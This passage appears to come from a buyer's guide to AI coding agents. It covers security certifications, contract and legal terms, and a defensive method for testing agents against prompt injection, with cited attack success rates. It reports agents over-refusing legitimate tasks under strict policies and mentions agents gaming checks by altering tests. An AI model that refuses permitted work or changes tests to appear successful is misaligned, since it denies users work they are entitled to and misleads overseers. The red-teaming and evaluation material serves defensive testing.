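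So none of these three schemes requires a measured test of resistance to prompt injection. A draft requirement from HITRUST, whose security framework is common in American healthcare, comes closer. It would require a company to run security assessments, such as AI red-teaming, before deploying a new model and at least once a year afterward. But the company could choose the kind of assessment, and the draft's examples of threats are poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and model inversion (extracting that data from the model).

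### AIUC-1 and tests of the agent itself

AIUC-1, a certification standard launched in 2025, does include testing the product with attacks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, wrote the standard. According to Lovable (2026), whose product builds apps from a user's description, it has 51 requirements and includes red-teaming by outsiders every quarter. Lovable announced in July that it was the first coding agent platform to earn the certificate.

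Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, then helps the vendor close them. It tests the agent against attacks including prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an independent auditor, such as Schellman, examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.

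AIUC-1 is much closer to what a buyer of a coding agent needs, because testers attack the agent. The quarterly tests also suit products that change often. However, the two firms involved are not equally independent. Schellman only assesses the vendor, while AIUC runs the tests and also helps the vendor prepare for them. The international rules for certifying management systems forbid a certification body from advising a client in this way, so that it never has to judge its own advice. Those rules don't apply to AIUC-1, so AIUC could still end up judging its own advice.

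In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser objects more broadly to AIUC's combination of roles. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance that certified vendors can buy. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies taking payment from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to use.

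AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC the opposite incentive, because it loses money if the agents it certifies cause harm. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that the insurance covers customers of a certified agent for the failures the standard is meant to prevent. The founders have a point, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears and what the policy excludes. The incentive will also be weak while claims are rare, since certificates bring in money now and losses may take years to appear. Publishing the test results would answer the objection better, because buyers could then judge the tests without trusting AIUC's motives.

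### What Cursor's certificates cover

Cursor now has all of these certificates. Its security page listed only a SOC 2 report until an update that ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, dates to August 25, 2026. Cursor's *Security* now lists four certificates and reports and promises a penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into the company's systems, at least once a year:

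| Evidence | What the assessor examines | Is a test of prompt injection required? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether Cursor's stated controls were suitable and worked over a period | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How Cursor manages information security | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How Cursor manages its AI systems | No, Cursor sets its own criteria for testing |
| AIUC-1 | Cursor's controls, and how its agents behave under attack | Yes |
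| Penetration test | Weaknesses that testers can find within an agreed scope | Only if the scope includes it |

The page gives no attack success rate. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras reports that Schellman carried out the audit and that evaluators tested Cursor's editor and cloud agents in two rounds covering several thousand scenarios. Moras writes that Cursor passed, "with its safeguards holding across both benign and adversarial conditions".

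Several thousand scenarios would be a far larger test than the 72 that Trajectory Labs used for Claude Code, provided they really differ. But a pass is less informative than a failure rate, because if the pass mark allowed 2% of attacks to succeed, an agent could fail 60 of 3,000 scenarios and still pass. Moras gives neither the pass mark nor the number of failures, and doesn't say whether Cursor changed anything between the two rounds. The announcement mentions insecure code, exposed secrets and destructive commands but not prompt injection, which Schellman lists among the standard's tests.

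The evaluators also used "a representative enterprise configuration" with Cursor's safeguards in place, so the result doesn't cover a developer who sets Cursor to run every command without review.

Moras says the full AIUC-1 report, with detailed results, is available through Cursor's trust portal. According to Cursor's *Security and compliance documents*, customers typically get access to the documents they request within one business day. A buyer should therefore ask for the report before drawing conclusions from the badge. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly results as well as the annual audit.

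### Contract terms that decide what a buyer can check

A buyer who wants to test a vendor's claim, or recover money if it proves false, depends mostly on the contract.

Some software contracts forbid customers to publish benchmarks without the vendor's consent. This is a DeWitt clause, named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose team published unflattering measurements of Oracle's database in the 1980s. Vendors argue that careless testers can configure a product badly and publish misleading results, which does happen. But the clause also suppresses careful tests, and it lets a vendor publish favorable results while stopping customers from publishing unfavorable ones.

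Amazon Web Services has used a better contract term, which lets customers publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat them and let Amazon benchmark their products in return. Others can then find and correct careless tests. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a clause that restricted reviews, because its wording was deceptive. The court did not outlaw every such clause, so a business customer should still read the contract before publishing a review or benchmark.

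**Security testing.** Vendors commonly forbid customers to probe their services or get around their safeguards. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, prohibited users from bypassing its protective measures and safety mitigations. Read literally, that would cover a customer that plants a harmless hidden instruction in its own project to see whether the agent obeys. Anthropic's commercial terms from 2025 prohibited reverse engineering, which a tester might need to learn why a defence failed. A vendor may allow some of this testing in a separate bug bounty policy, but a buyer is safer with written permission that names the accounts, systems and methods.

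Where a vendor handles personal data for a customer, Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires their contract to allow audits. Vendors often offer a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate instead of an inspection, which is sensible for a vendor with thousands of customers who can't all send inspectors. But these documents don't measure resistance to prompt injection.

A test result may no longer hold once the vendor replaces the model. In the AIShellJack study, attack success rates differed between models in the same version of Cursor. SOC 2 controls often include a promise to announce important changes, but METR's version covers "critical system changes that may affect their processing", which may not clearly include a new model. A contract can settle this by requiring notice of any change to the model, the automatic approval rules or the default permissions. It can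 also let the customer stay on the old version while repeating its tests.

**Liability.** Business software contracts often limit what a vendor must pay to the fees from the previous twelve months. Suppose a company pays $40 a month for each of 50 developers, and a manipulated agent leaks code worth $2 million. Under such a limit, the company could recover at most $24,000, or 1.2% of its loss. OpenAI excludes its elevated-risk features from its standard warranties.

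Vendors have a reasonable case for capping their liability. They can't see what secrets a customer keeps in its code or which permissions it gives the agent, and unlimited liability would make a $40 subscription impossible to sell. But a vendor that advertises strong resistance to attack and accepts almost none of the cost when that resistance fails gives buyers little reason to believe the advertisement. A large customer can ask for a higher cap on leaks caused by the vendor's product, or for a warranty that repeats the security claim and names the product version and settings it applies to. If the vendor refuses to put its advertised claim in the contract, the refusal is useful evidence about how far to trust that claim.

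### When advertising law demands evidence

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, the advertiser must have at least that much.

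This rule applies differently to the claims described earlier. Microsoft's description of Copilot as a "competitive advantage" is probably puffery, vague praise that nobody takes as a statement of fact. GitHub needs research to support its statement that research shows Copilot increases productivity. It has some, though the Copilot trials tested versions from 2022 and 2023. Anthropic needs data to support its figure of 25% more pull requests, based on the comparison a reasonable customer would take the figure to mean.

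The FTC applied this rule to AI in its case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the underlying model had been trained on academic writing and was right only 53% of the time in a test on general text. Workado agreed to an order, finalized that August, that bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

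The alleged mistake, measuring performance on one kind of material and advertising it for all kinds, also makes security figures misleading. A vendor would have a similar problem if it tested its agent against a fixed set of attacks and told customers that the agent resists all prompt injection. Anthropic's written claim about auto mode is much safer because it describes the test and warns that some risk remains.

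The FTC doesn't approve advertisements in advance, and vendors don't have to show their evidence to anyone who asks. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, although they may have claims under state law, and competitors can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The rule therefore gives most buyers a reason to think that evidence exists, but doesn't let them see it.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading consumers, and its Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive of 2006 protects businesses, which buy most coding agents. Under both, a court or authority can order an advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

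The 2006 directive requires comparisons with an identifiable competitor to be objective and to concern features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. In a 2006 case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell people where they can easily find them. A vendor that advertised in Europe that its product had a lower attack success rate than a named rival's would need to explain how to check the claim, and a percentage from a secret set of attacks might not be enough.

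### Product security and liability in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including commercial software. A coding agent that developers install on their computers will normally fall under it, along with the online services that the vendor provides to make the agent work. A service that customers use only through a website may fall outside it. The Act came into force in December 2024, but its obligations arrive in stages:

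| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | Products must meet the Act's security requirements, and manufacturers must document how |

The reporting duty therefore already applies. A manufacturer must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. An incident like the tampering with Amazon's Q Developer would probably trigger the duty, but demonstrations such as Legit Security's theft of code from GitLab Duo would not, because the researchers had no malicious purpose.

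From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings, test them regularly and fix vulnerabilities through updates. They will also have to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a strict reading of this rule would take all coding agents off the market. Regulators are more likely to treat prompt injection as a risk that vendors must reduce, for example by limiting what an agent can reach by default, and to apply the ban on known vulnerabilities only to specific flaws, such as code that runs before a permission prompt appears. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, and the technical documents go to authorities on request, not to customers.

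The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation, and EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Until then, the 1985 rules still apply. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not negligent. A contract can't exclude this liability. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

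These are strong rights, but they belong only to individuals and cover only death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A company whose source code leaks through a manipulated agent therefore has no claim under the directive and must rely on its contract, including any liability cap. A hobbyist might have a claim if an agent deletes their family photographs.

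Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, but ordinary coding agents aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 requires companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. This testing concerns large-scale risks from the model, and the companies don't have to give customers the results. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

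### What protects outside researchers

The law gives buyers so little of the vendor's evidence that they depend heavily on outsiders who test products without permission. In the United States, the main criminal risk to these testers is prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Under Justice Department policy since 2022, prosecutors should not bring charges under this law for good-faith security research, which means finding or fixing a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and mainly to make people safer. Demanding money to keep quiet about a flaw is not good faith.

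The policy limits only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a state from prosecuting or a vendor from suing. The department can also change it. Copyright law is a separate risk because it restricts breaking digital locks on software. An exemption for good-faith security research runs until October 2027. In 2024, however, the US Copyright Office recommended against a further exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. It concluded that the researchers' main obstacle was companies' control over their own platforms.

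Researchers probably commit no crime when they install a coding agent on a personal computer, attack it with harmless instructions and use no one else's data. But the agent usually depends on a model on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can end the research without going to court by closing the researcher's account for breaking its terms.

Legal protection for security researchers varies across Europe. Belgium and Portugal protect researchers who meet certain conditions, such as reporting flaws promptly and doing no more than necessary to prove them, while other countries offer less certainty. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, but it doesn't give general immunity to the people who submit them.

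Vendors have good reasons to restrict testing. An attack on a shared service can expose other customers' data, criminals can pose as researchers, and publishing a method before the vendor has fixed the flaw can cause harm. Automatic monitoring also can't easily distinguish a researcher's attack from a criminal's. Researchers reply that vendors can refuse permission to avoid embarrassment, and that attackers won't ask for permission.

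The vendors' reasons justify some restrictions but not a general ban. A vendor could allow anyone to test the product on their own accounts with their own data, promise not to sue them or close their accounts for doing so, and ask for a fixed delay before publication. This would keep other customers safe and give the vendor time to fix any flaws. Under such terms, joaxcar could have published the warning about GitLab Duo's links within a few months, and companies considering Duo in late 2024 could have read it before they signed.

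## How can a buyer test a tool before relying on it?

Outside researchers may never test the version, settings and kind of work that matter to a company, but the company can test them itself. A small security team needs a few weeks and a computer it can wipe. It also needs written permission from the vendor, because vendors often restrict security testing.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a January 2026 draft guide for organisations that test AI systems, including those that only use them. It covers defining objectives, then running the test, then analysing and reporting the results. A small company can follow the same order. In an invented example, a company with 200 developers maintains a free public software library and a private payments service, and wants a coding agent to fix reported bugs.

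### Write down who the attacker is

The threat model can fit on one page. For this company, the attacker is a stranger with a free GitHub account who can write bug reports, comments and proposed changes on the public library. The attacker wants the private payments code or the key used to publish new versions of the library. The company excludes dishonest employees and a break-in at the vendor from the test.

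These choices determine where the team puts its attack text. A stranger can't edit the company's own coding rule file, so an attack placed there would test the agent against a different kind of attacker. But if the developers download rule files from the internet, the test should include those files.

The team should also rank the attacker's goals by how much damage each would do and report the success rate for each one separately. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals, but the rate varied widely by goal. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. A company could tolerate a high success rate for the harmless email but not for the theft and deletion of files.

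### Build a repository with nothing to lose

The team copies a real project to a computer or virtual machine that it can wipe, and removes every real password and key from the copy. It also creates new accounts for the tool and the site that hosts the code. An agent such as GitLab Duo can open whatever its user can open, so testing it from a developer's normal account could expose real projects.

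The team then adds fake secrets, which are unique strings that look like keys but unlock nothing. If one appears in the agent's answer or an outgoing request, the agent has leaked it. CodeIPI, from UK Government BEIS, uses this method. It detects other kinds of attack by looking for a unique marker in the commands the agent runs, and by comparing the project's files before and after each run.

Most commercial agents have to contact a model on the vendor's servers, so the team can't disconnect the computer completely. Instead, the team can allow that one connection and redirect all other traffic to a recording server on the same machine. Zhu and colleagues used a mock server like this to catch the file their planted code tried to send out.

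The test environment is a sandbox, which can make the tool look safer than it is. Suppose the agent tries to send a fake key to an outside address and a barrier the team added for the test stops it. Developers who use the tool at work won't have that barrier, so the team should count this as a successful attack unless the configuration being tested would also have stopped it.

The agent should also not be able to tell easily that it is being tested. Day and colleagues recommend using neutral folder names and saving the planted files into the project's history before the agent starts, because it may otherwise see them in a list of recent unsaved changes. In their experiment, a folder name that mentioned prompt injection testing did not measurably change the attack success rate, but they used only one model, from 2025, and newer models may be more likely to notice such clues.

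### Fix the version and compare three configurations

The team records the tool and model versions, every setting and the date, and turns off automatic updates. The vendor may still change the model on its own servers. To keep such a change from distorting the comparison, the team should run the configurations in mixed order over a few days rather than finish one before starting the next.

Three configurations cover most of the decisions a buyer has to make:

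| | Default | Restricted | Sandboxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | Whatever the vendor allows at installation | The project, and only issues and comments by staff | The project and all its issues and comments |
| What it can do | Whatever the vendor allows at installation | Change files, but not publish or post anything | Run commands freely inside the isolated environment |
| Network | Vendor's default | Vendor's default | A short list of approved addresses |
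| Where the fake secrets are | Where developers normally keep real ones | The same places | The same places, outside the sandbox |

What to test depends on the product. GitLab, for example, lets a customer switch its prompt injection scanner from recording suspected attacks to blocking them. GitLab also suggests two ways to limit an agent's access. The agent can read widely but write only to the developer's own computer, where a person can check its output before posting it, or it can write widely but read only from a trusted folder. A customer could test each of these setups and compare agents that run in a developer's editor with sandboxed agents that run on a remote server.

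If the tool uses permission prompts, the team can approve every prompt and record when each appeared. It can then report how many attacks succeeded in total, and how many succeeded without a prompt that would have let a person stop them. The first number applies if developers approve everything, and the second applies if they reject every attack that a prompt lets them stop. Anthropic's finding that users approve the vast majority of prompts suggests that the first will usually be closer to the truth. CIPR can't help a buyer choose between the two numbers, because Zhu and colleagues tested only agents that could act without approval.

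### Choose ordinary tasks and harmless planted text

The tasks should come from the company's recent work, such as fixing a closed bug, updating a component, explaining an unfamiliar module or running the tests. Running the tests is worth including because it was the riskiest request in CIPR.

The planted text is a request for something harmless that no honest task requires, such as creating an empty file with a random name. To test for a goal such as theft, the team plants a request for one of the fake secrets. The team only has to learn whether a stranger's words can make the agent do something its user did not ask for, so it doesn't need working malware or real attack text from the internet.

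CodeIPI is a useful model for the mix of test tasks, with 35 that contain planted text and 10 that are clean. The planted text appears in bug reports, code comments and introductory files (ten tasks each) and in configuration files (five). A company should adjust these proportions to its threat model and vary where the text appears within the project. When Day and colleagues put an instruction in source code two folders deep, the agent carried it out in 38% of sessions. At four folders deep, the rate was 8.5%, because the agent opened the file less often and was less likely to obey the instruction after opening it.

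The scenarios also have to differ from one another. The nearly identical results for many variants in IssueTrojanBench suggest that planting the same sentence in sixty files is close to testing a single scenario. The team should vary the task, where the text is planted, the attacker's goal and how the attacker tries to persuade the agent.

### Decide in advance what to count

Before the first run, the team writes down what it will record for each task:

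- whether the agent opened or ran the planted material;
- whether it performed the marker action or exposed a fake secret;
- whether it completed the user's task, according to tests the team has written;
- whether it warned the user, and whether the warning came before or after the harmful step;
- how many of its actions the tool blocked or sent to a person for approval.

A buyer should judge whether an attack succeeded by what the agent did. An agent can write that it is ignoring a suspicious instruction and then follow it, or say it will follow the instruction and then fail to. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores an attack by which tool the agent called and the exact input it passed.

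The first item needs care too. When Zhu and colleagues asked agents to run a project's tests, the agents opened the infected file in 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those, or 37.1% of all runs. The overall success rate was higher, at 44.7%, because in another 7.6% of runs the infected code ran although the agent had never opened the file. A team that recorded only which files the agent read would think the attack had never reached the agent in those runs.

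### Why a tool that refuses everything must not win

If the team counted only successful attacks, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. In CodeIPI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini resisted 30 of the 35 attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 24. But GPT-4o mini completed 20 of the 45 tasks, and Sonnet 4 completed all of them. Both models are old, but a buyer who compared new ones on resistance alone could be misled in the same way.

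Strict rules can have this effect on a good model. *CARI* (2026) gave agents either a general warning about misleading text or a detailed policy that banned several kinds of risky action. It paired each malicious request with a harmless one that needed a similar action and arrived in the same way, through a failing test:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general warning | 94.7% | 100% |
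| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, general warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, detailed policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The policy stopped most of the attacks, but it also made GPT-5.4 mini refuse or fail nearly four fifths of the legitimate requests. A buyer should likewise pair each attack with a similar legitimate task. For example, if an attack tries to get the agent to read a password file, the legitimate task should give it a good reason to read a similar file.

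Clean tasks also reveal false alarms, but ten are too few to measure how often they happen. None of the five models in CodeIPI refused any of its ten clean tasks, but a tool that wrongly refuses 20% of clean tasks would refuse none of ten about 11% of the time. So the invented company should run about as many clean tasks as attack scenarios.

A defence can make a tool less useful in ways that are harder to notice than a refusal. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tests whether a defence silently removes suspicious text that belongs in the answer, using tasks such as copying a paragraph exactly. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a bug summary that leaves out a necessary step because the step was written as a command. *LivePI* (2026) measures the share of an agent's ordinary actions that a defence blocks or sends for review. That share was low for a two-layer defence across 123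 everyday tasks, so good protection need not make an agent much less useful.

### How many scenarios does the team need?

If no attack succeeds, the number of independent scenarios determines how high the true rate could still be. The team needs 59 scenarios to exclude a rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 to exclude a rate above 1%. Smaller tests can still find serious weaknesses:

| Scenarios | Highest plausible rate if no attack succeeds | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% |
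|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 100% |

If we assume each scenario takes half an hour to write and check, 59 scenarios take about 30 hours and 299 take about 150. Most small teams can realistically manage 59 but not 299.

When only a few attacks succeed in a test, the true success rate remains very uncertain. If 2 attacks succeed in 40 scenarios, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. The team can't tell whether attacks on the agent rarely succeed or succeed about one time in six.

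Repeating the same scenarios doesn't replace testing new ones. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack cases with a safety check in place, and gives an upper bound of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions. But its 130 scenarios, including those without attacks, produced 390 cases, or three each. The 240 attack cases therefore probably come from only 80 scenarios, for which the same formula gives an upper bound of about 4.6%.

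Repeating a test still helps find attacks that work only some of the time. In the NIST test, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the attacker had 25 attempts at each goal. The company could run each scenario three times and count it as a failure if any attack succeeds. NIST has also published a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty in test results, though a small team can manage by counting scenarios.

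The team should set the pass mark before it sees any results. If the rule allows no successful attacks in 59 scenarios, a good agent with a true attack success rate of 1% would fail about 45% of the time. With 93 scenarios, the team can allow one successful attack and still exclude a rate above 5%, and the same agent would fail about 24% of the time. The team must not add scenarios after a failure until the result looks acceptable.

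Comparing configurations takes fewer scenarios than measuring an attack success rate, because every configuration faces the same attacks. Suppose seven attacks succeed with the default settings but fail in the sandbox, and none does the reverse. If the sandbox made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur less than 2% of the time. That would be good evidence that the sandbox helps, though the company still wouldn't know either success rate precisely.

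### Run the test, check the scores and repeat it

Each run should start from a fresh copy of the project, so that a file left by one attack can't affect the next. The team should keep a full record of every run, including the commands, the prompts and the agent's final answer.

A second person then scores every apparent success and a sample of at least 40 other runs, without knowing which configuration produced each one. If the two people agree on all 40, the first scorer's error rate on such runs is probably below about 7%. If they disagree on several, the definitions are unclear, and the team should rewrite them and score everything again.

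Automatic scoring needs this check as much as human scoring does. In April 2026, CodeIPI's maintainers corrected its test for stolen secrets, which had not covered the text returned by the agent's tools. The published results come from the uncorrected version, so they may omit some leaks. Agents can also appear to finish a task by cheating, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. NIST recommends reading the records for signs of cheating and giving agents clear rules about what they may use.

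The company should repeat the whole test when the vendor replaces the model or changes the approval rules. After smaller updates, running twenty scenarios can reveal a large decline. An update that improves resistance overall can still weaken it against attacks that arrive by one route. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted 31 of CodeIPI's 35 attacks, compared with 24 for Sonnet 4, but it resisted only four of the five in configuration files, while Sonnet 4 resisted all five. A difference of one scenario could easily be chance, so the company should write more scenarios of that type.

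### Measure the time saved on whole tasks

The company needs a pilot to find out whether the agent is worth any risk at all, because a security test can't show that. The best design to follow is that of METR's first trial, in which Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task.

*Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) adapts that design for companies. Developers estimate each task before a random draw decides whether they may use AI, since people who expect to use it may give lower estimates. The company then compares how far actual times differ from estimates with and without AI. It makes this comparison within each person or team, because some always estimate too low. Tasks with and without AI alternate over the same weeks, so if the company's planning process improves, both groups benefit and the improvement isn't credited to AI.

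The clock should keep running after the developer submits the code. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. In this invented example, the agent seems to save a lot of time until the company counts that work:

| Hours of human work | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or directing | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Review by a colleague | 0.5 | 1.0 |
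| Corrections in the next four weeks | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.75 | 5.5 |

Writing takes 40% less time, but the whole task takes only 4% less. The company should also count abandoned tasks. It should ask developers to run one agent at a time during the pilot, because Becker and colleagues found that time records were unreliable when people ran several at once.

A short pilot can detect a large time saving but not a small one. METR's first trial used 246 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. Twenty developers who each finish three tasks a week would complete about that many tasks in four weeks. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many.

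Developers may refuse to work without AI or hold back the tasks where it helps most, which would distort the result. Shore suggests that most companies will in practice be comparing heavy use of expensive AI with light use of cheap AI. A company could also compare the default agent with the sandboxed one. Developers have less reason to object, because they get an agent either way, and the company learns how much time the sandbox adds. It would still need some tasks done without AI to learn how much time the agent saves overall.

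### Put the benefit and the risk in one calculation

Every figure in this example is an assumption. If 200 developers each save 2 hours a week, an hour is worth $75, and they work 46 weeks a year, the yearly benefit is:

200 × 2 × $75 × 46 = $1.38 million

Suppose a successful attack would cost the company $3 million. The expected yearly loss is then $3 million times the probability of a successful attack that year. This loss would cancel the whole $1.38 million benefit at a probability of 46% (1.38 ÷ 3 = 0.46).

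That threshold depends heavily on how much time developers save in the pilot. If they save only half an hour a week, the benefit falls to $345,000, and an 11.5% added probability of a $3 million loss cancels it. If they save nothing, no added risk is worth taking. The calculation leaves out the subscription price and assumes that developers put the saved hours to good use. A company that couldn't survive a $3 million loss should stay far below the threshold.

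To connect the threshold with the security test, the company has to estimate how many attacks its agent will face. Suppose it faces one a month, each independent of the others, and every successful attack causes the full loss. At an attack success rate of 5%, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 46%, which is the point at which the agent stops being worthwhile. At 1%, the chance is about 11%. In this example, a clean result in 59 scenarios isn't enough to show that the agent is worth using, because it excludes only rates above 5%. If the agent reads nothing from strangers, it might face no attacks for years, and 59 scenarios could be plenty.

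Restricting the agent's access reduces the likelihood and cost of an incident, but it can also reduce the time saved. These figures are also assumptions:

| | Default | Sandboxed | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per developer each week | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Yearly benefit | $1,380,000 | $1,242,000 | $690,000 |
| Yearly probability of an incident | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Cost of an incident | $3,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
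| Expected yearly loss | $300,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Benefit minus expected loss | $1,080,000 | $1,192,000 | $680,000 |

The sandbox is the best choice here because it gives up $138,000 of saved time but prevents $250,000 of expected losses. The restricted agent is the safest of the three, but it gives up $690,000 of saved time to prevent $290,000 of expected losses. The order could change with other assumptions. For example, if the default agent had a 40% chance of causing an incident, its expected loss would be $1.2 million, and even the restricted agent would be far better than the default.

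The probability of an incident is the least certain number in the table, because nobody has good data on how often companies face these attacks. The company should try several values and see whether its decision changes. A cheap sandbox will usually look worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities, but a restriction that halves the tool's benefit needs stronger evidence of danger.

### What the test will miss

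The planted text is a fixed set of attacks, so a good result shows little about how the tool would handle an attacker who studies it. NIST's researchers and their British colleagues developed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one set of tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about a particular customer.

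One public competition that NIST helped to analyse drew more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to manipulate 13 models. A small team can't match that effort, but someone on it could spend a day or two revising the attack scenarios that failed. A successful attack would reveal a real weakness, though failed ones would be very little evidence that the tool resists manipulation.

The test can also miss ordinary software flaws, such as code that runs when a developer opens a project, and attacks that need several harmless-looking steps over many days. It won't detect tampering with the vendor's updates or show how the vendor stores the company's data. The buyer has to cover these gaps by relying on outside researchers, installing updates promptly and limiting what the agent can reach.

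### What to ask if the company can't run the test

A company with no security staff can still try ten scenarios. If an agent obeys 20% of the planted instructions, ten scenarios have an 89% chance of revealing at least one failure. Passing all ten proves little, but a failure is a good reason to restrict the agent or choose another. The company could also pay someone to run CodeIPI, which is public. But it tests a model inside its own simple harness, so the result may not hold for a commercial product built on the same model.

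Otherwise the company depends on the vendor's answers to questions such as these:

- Which version and settings did you test, and are they the ones we will get by default?
- Could the attacker in your test write in the places where strangers can write to us?
- How many different scenarios did you use, and in how many did at least one attack succeed?
- Did anyone adapt the attacks to this version of your product, and how long did they try?
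- In the same test, how many ordinary tasks did the agent complete, and how many did it wrongly refuse or flag?
- What can the agent still read, change and send if it obeys an attacker?
- Can we turn off its network access, its access to other projects and its ability to post, and which features stop working if we do?
- Will our records show every file it read and every command it ran?
- Will you tell us before you change the model or the approval rules, and can we delay the change?
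- May we test the product and publish what we find?
- Which of these answers will you put in the contract?

A vendor that has tested its product properly can answer most of these questions in an afternoon without revealing any attacks. If the vendor can't, or offers only certificates and a general assurance, the buyer should assume that text written by a stranger can control the agent. The buyer can still use the agent in a sandbox, on public code and with no access to real keys, and give it more access once there is better evidence.
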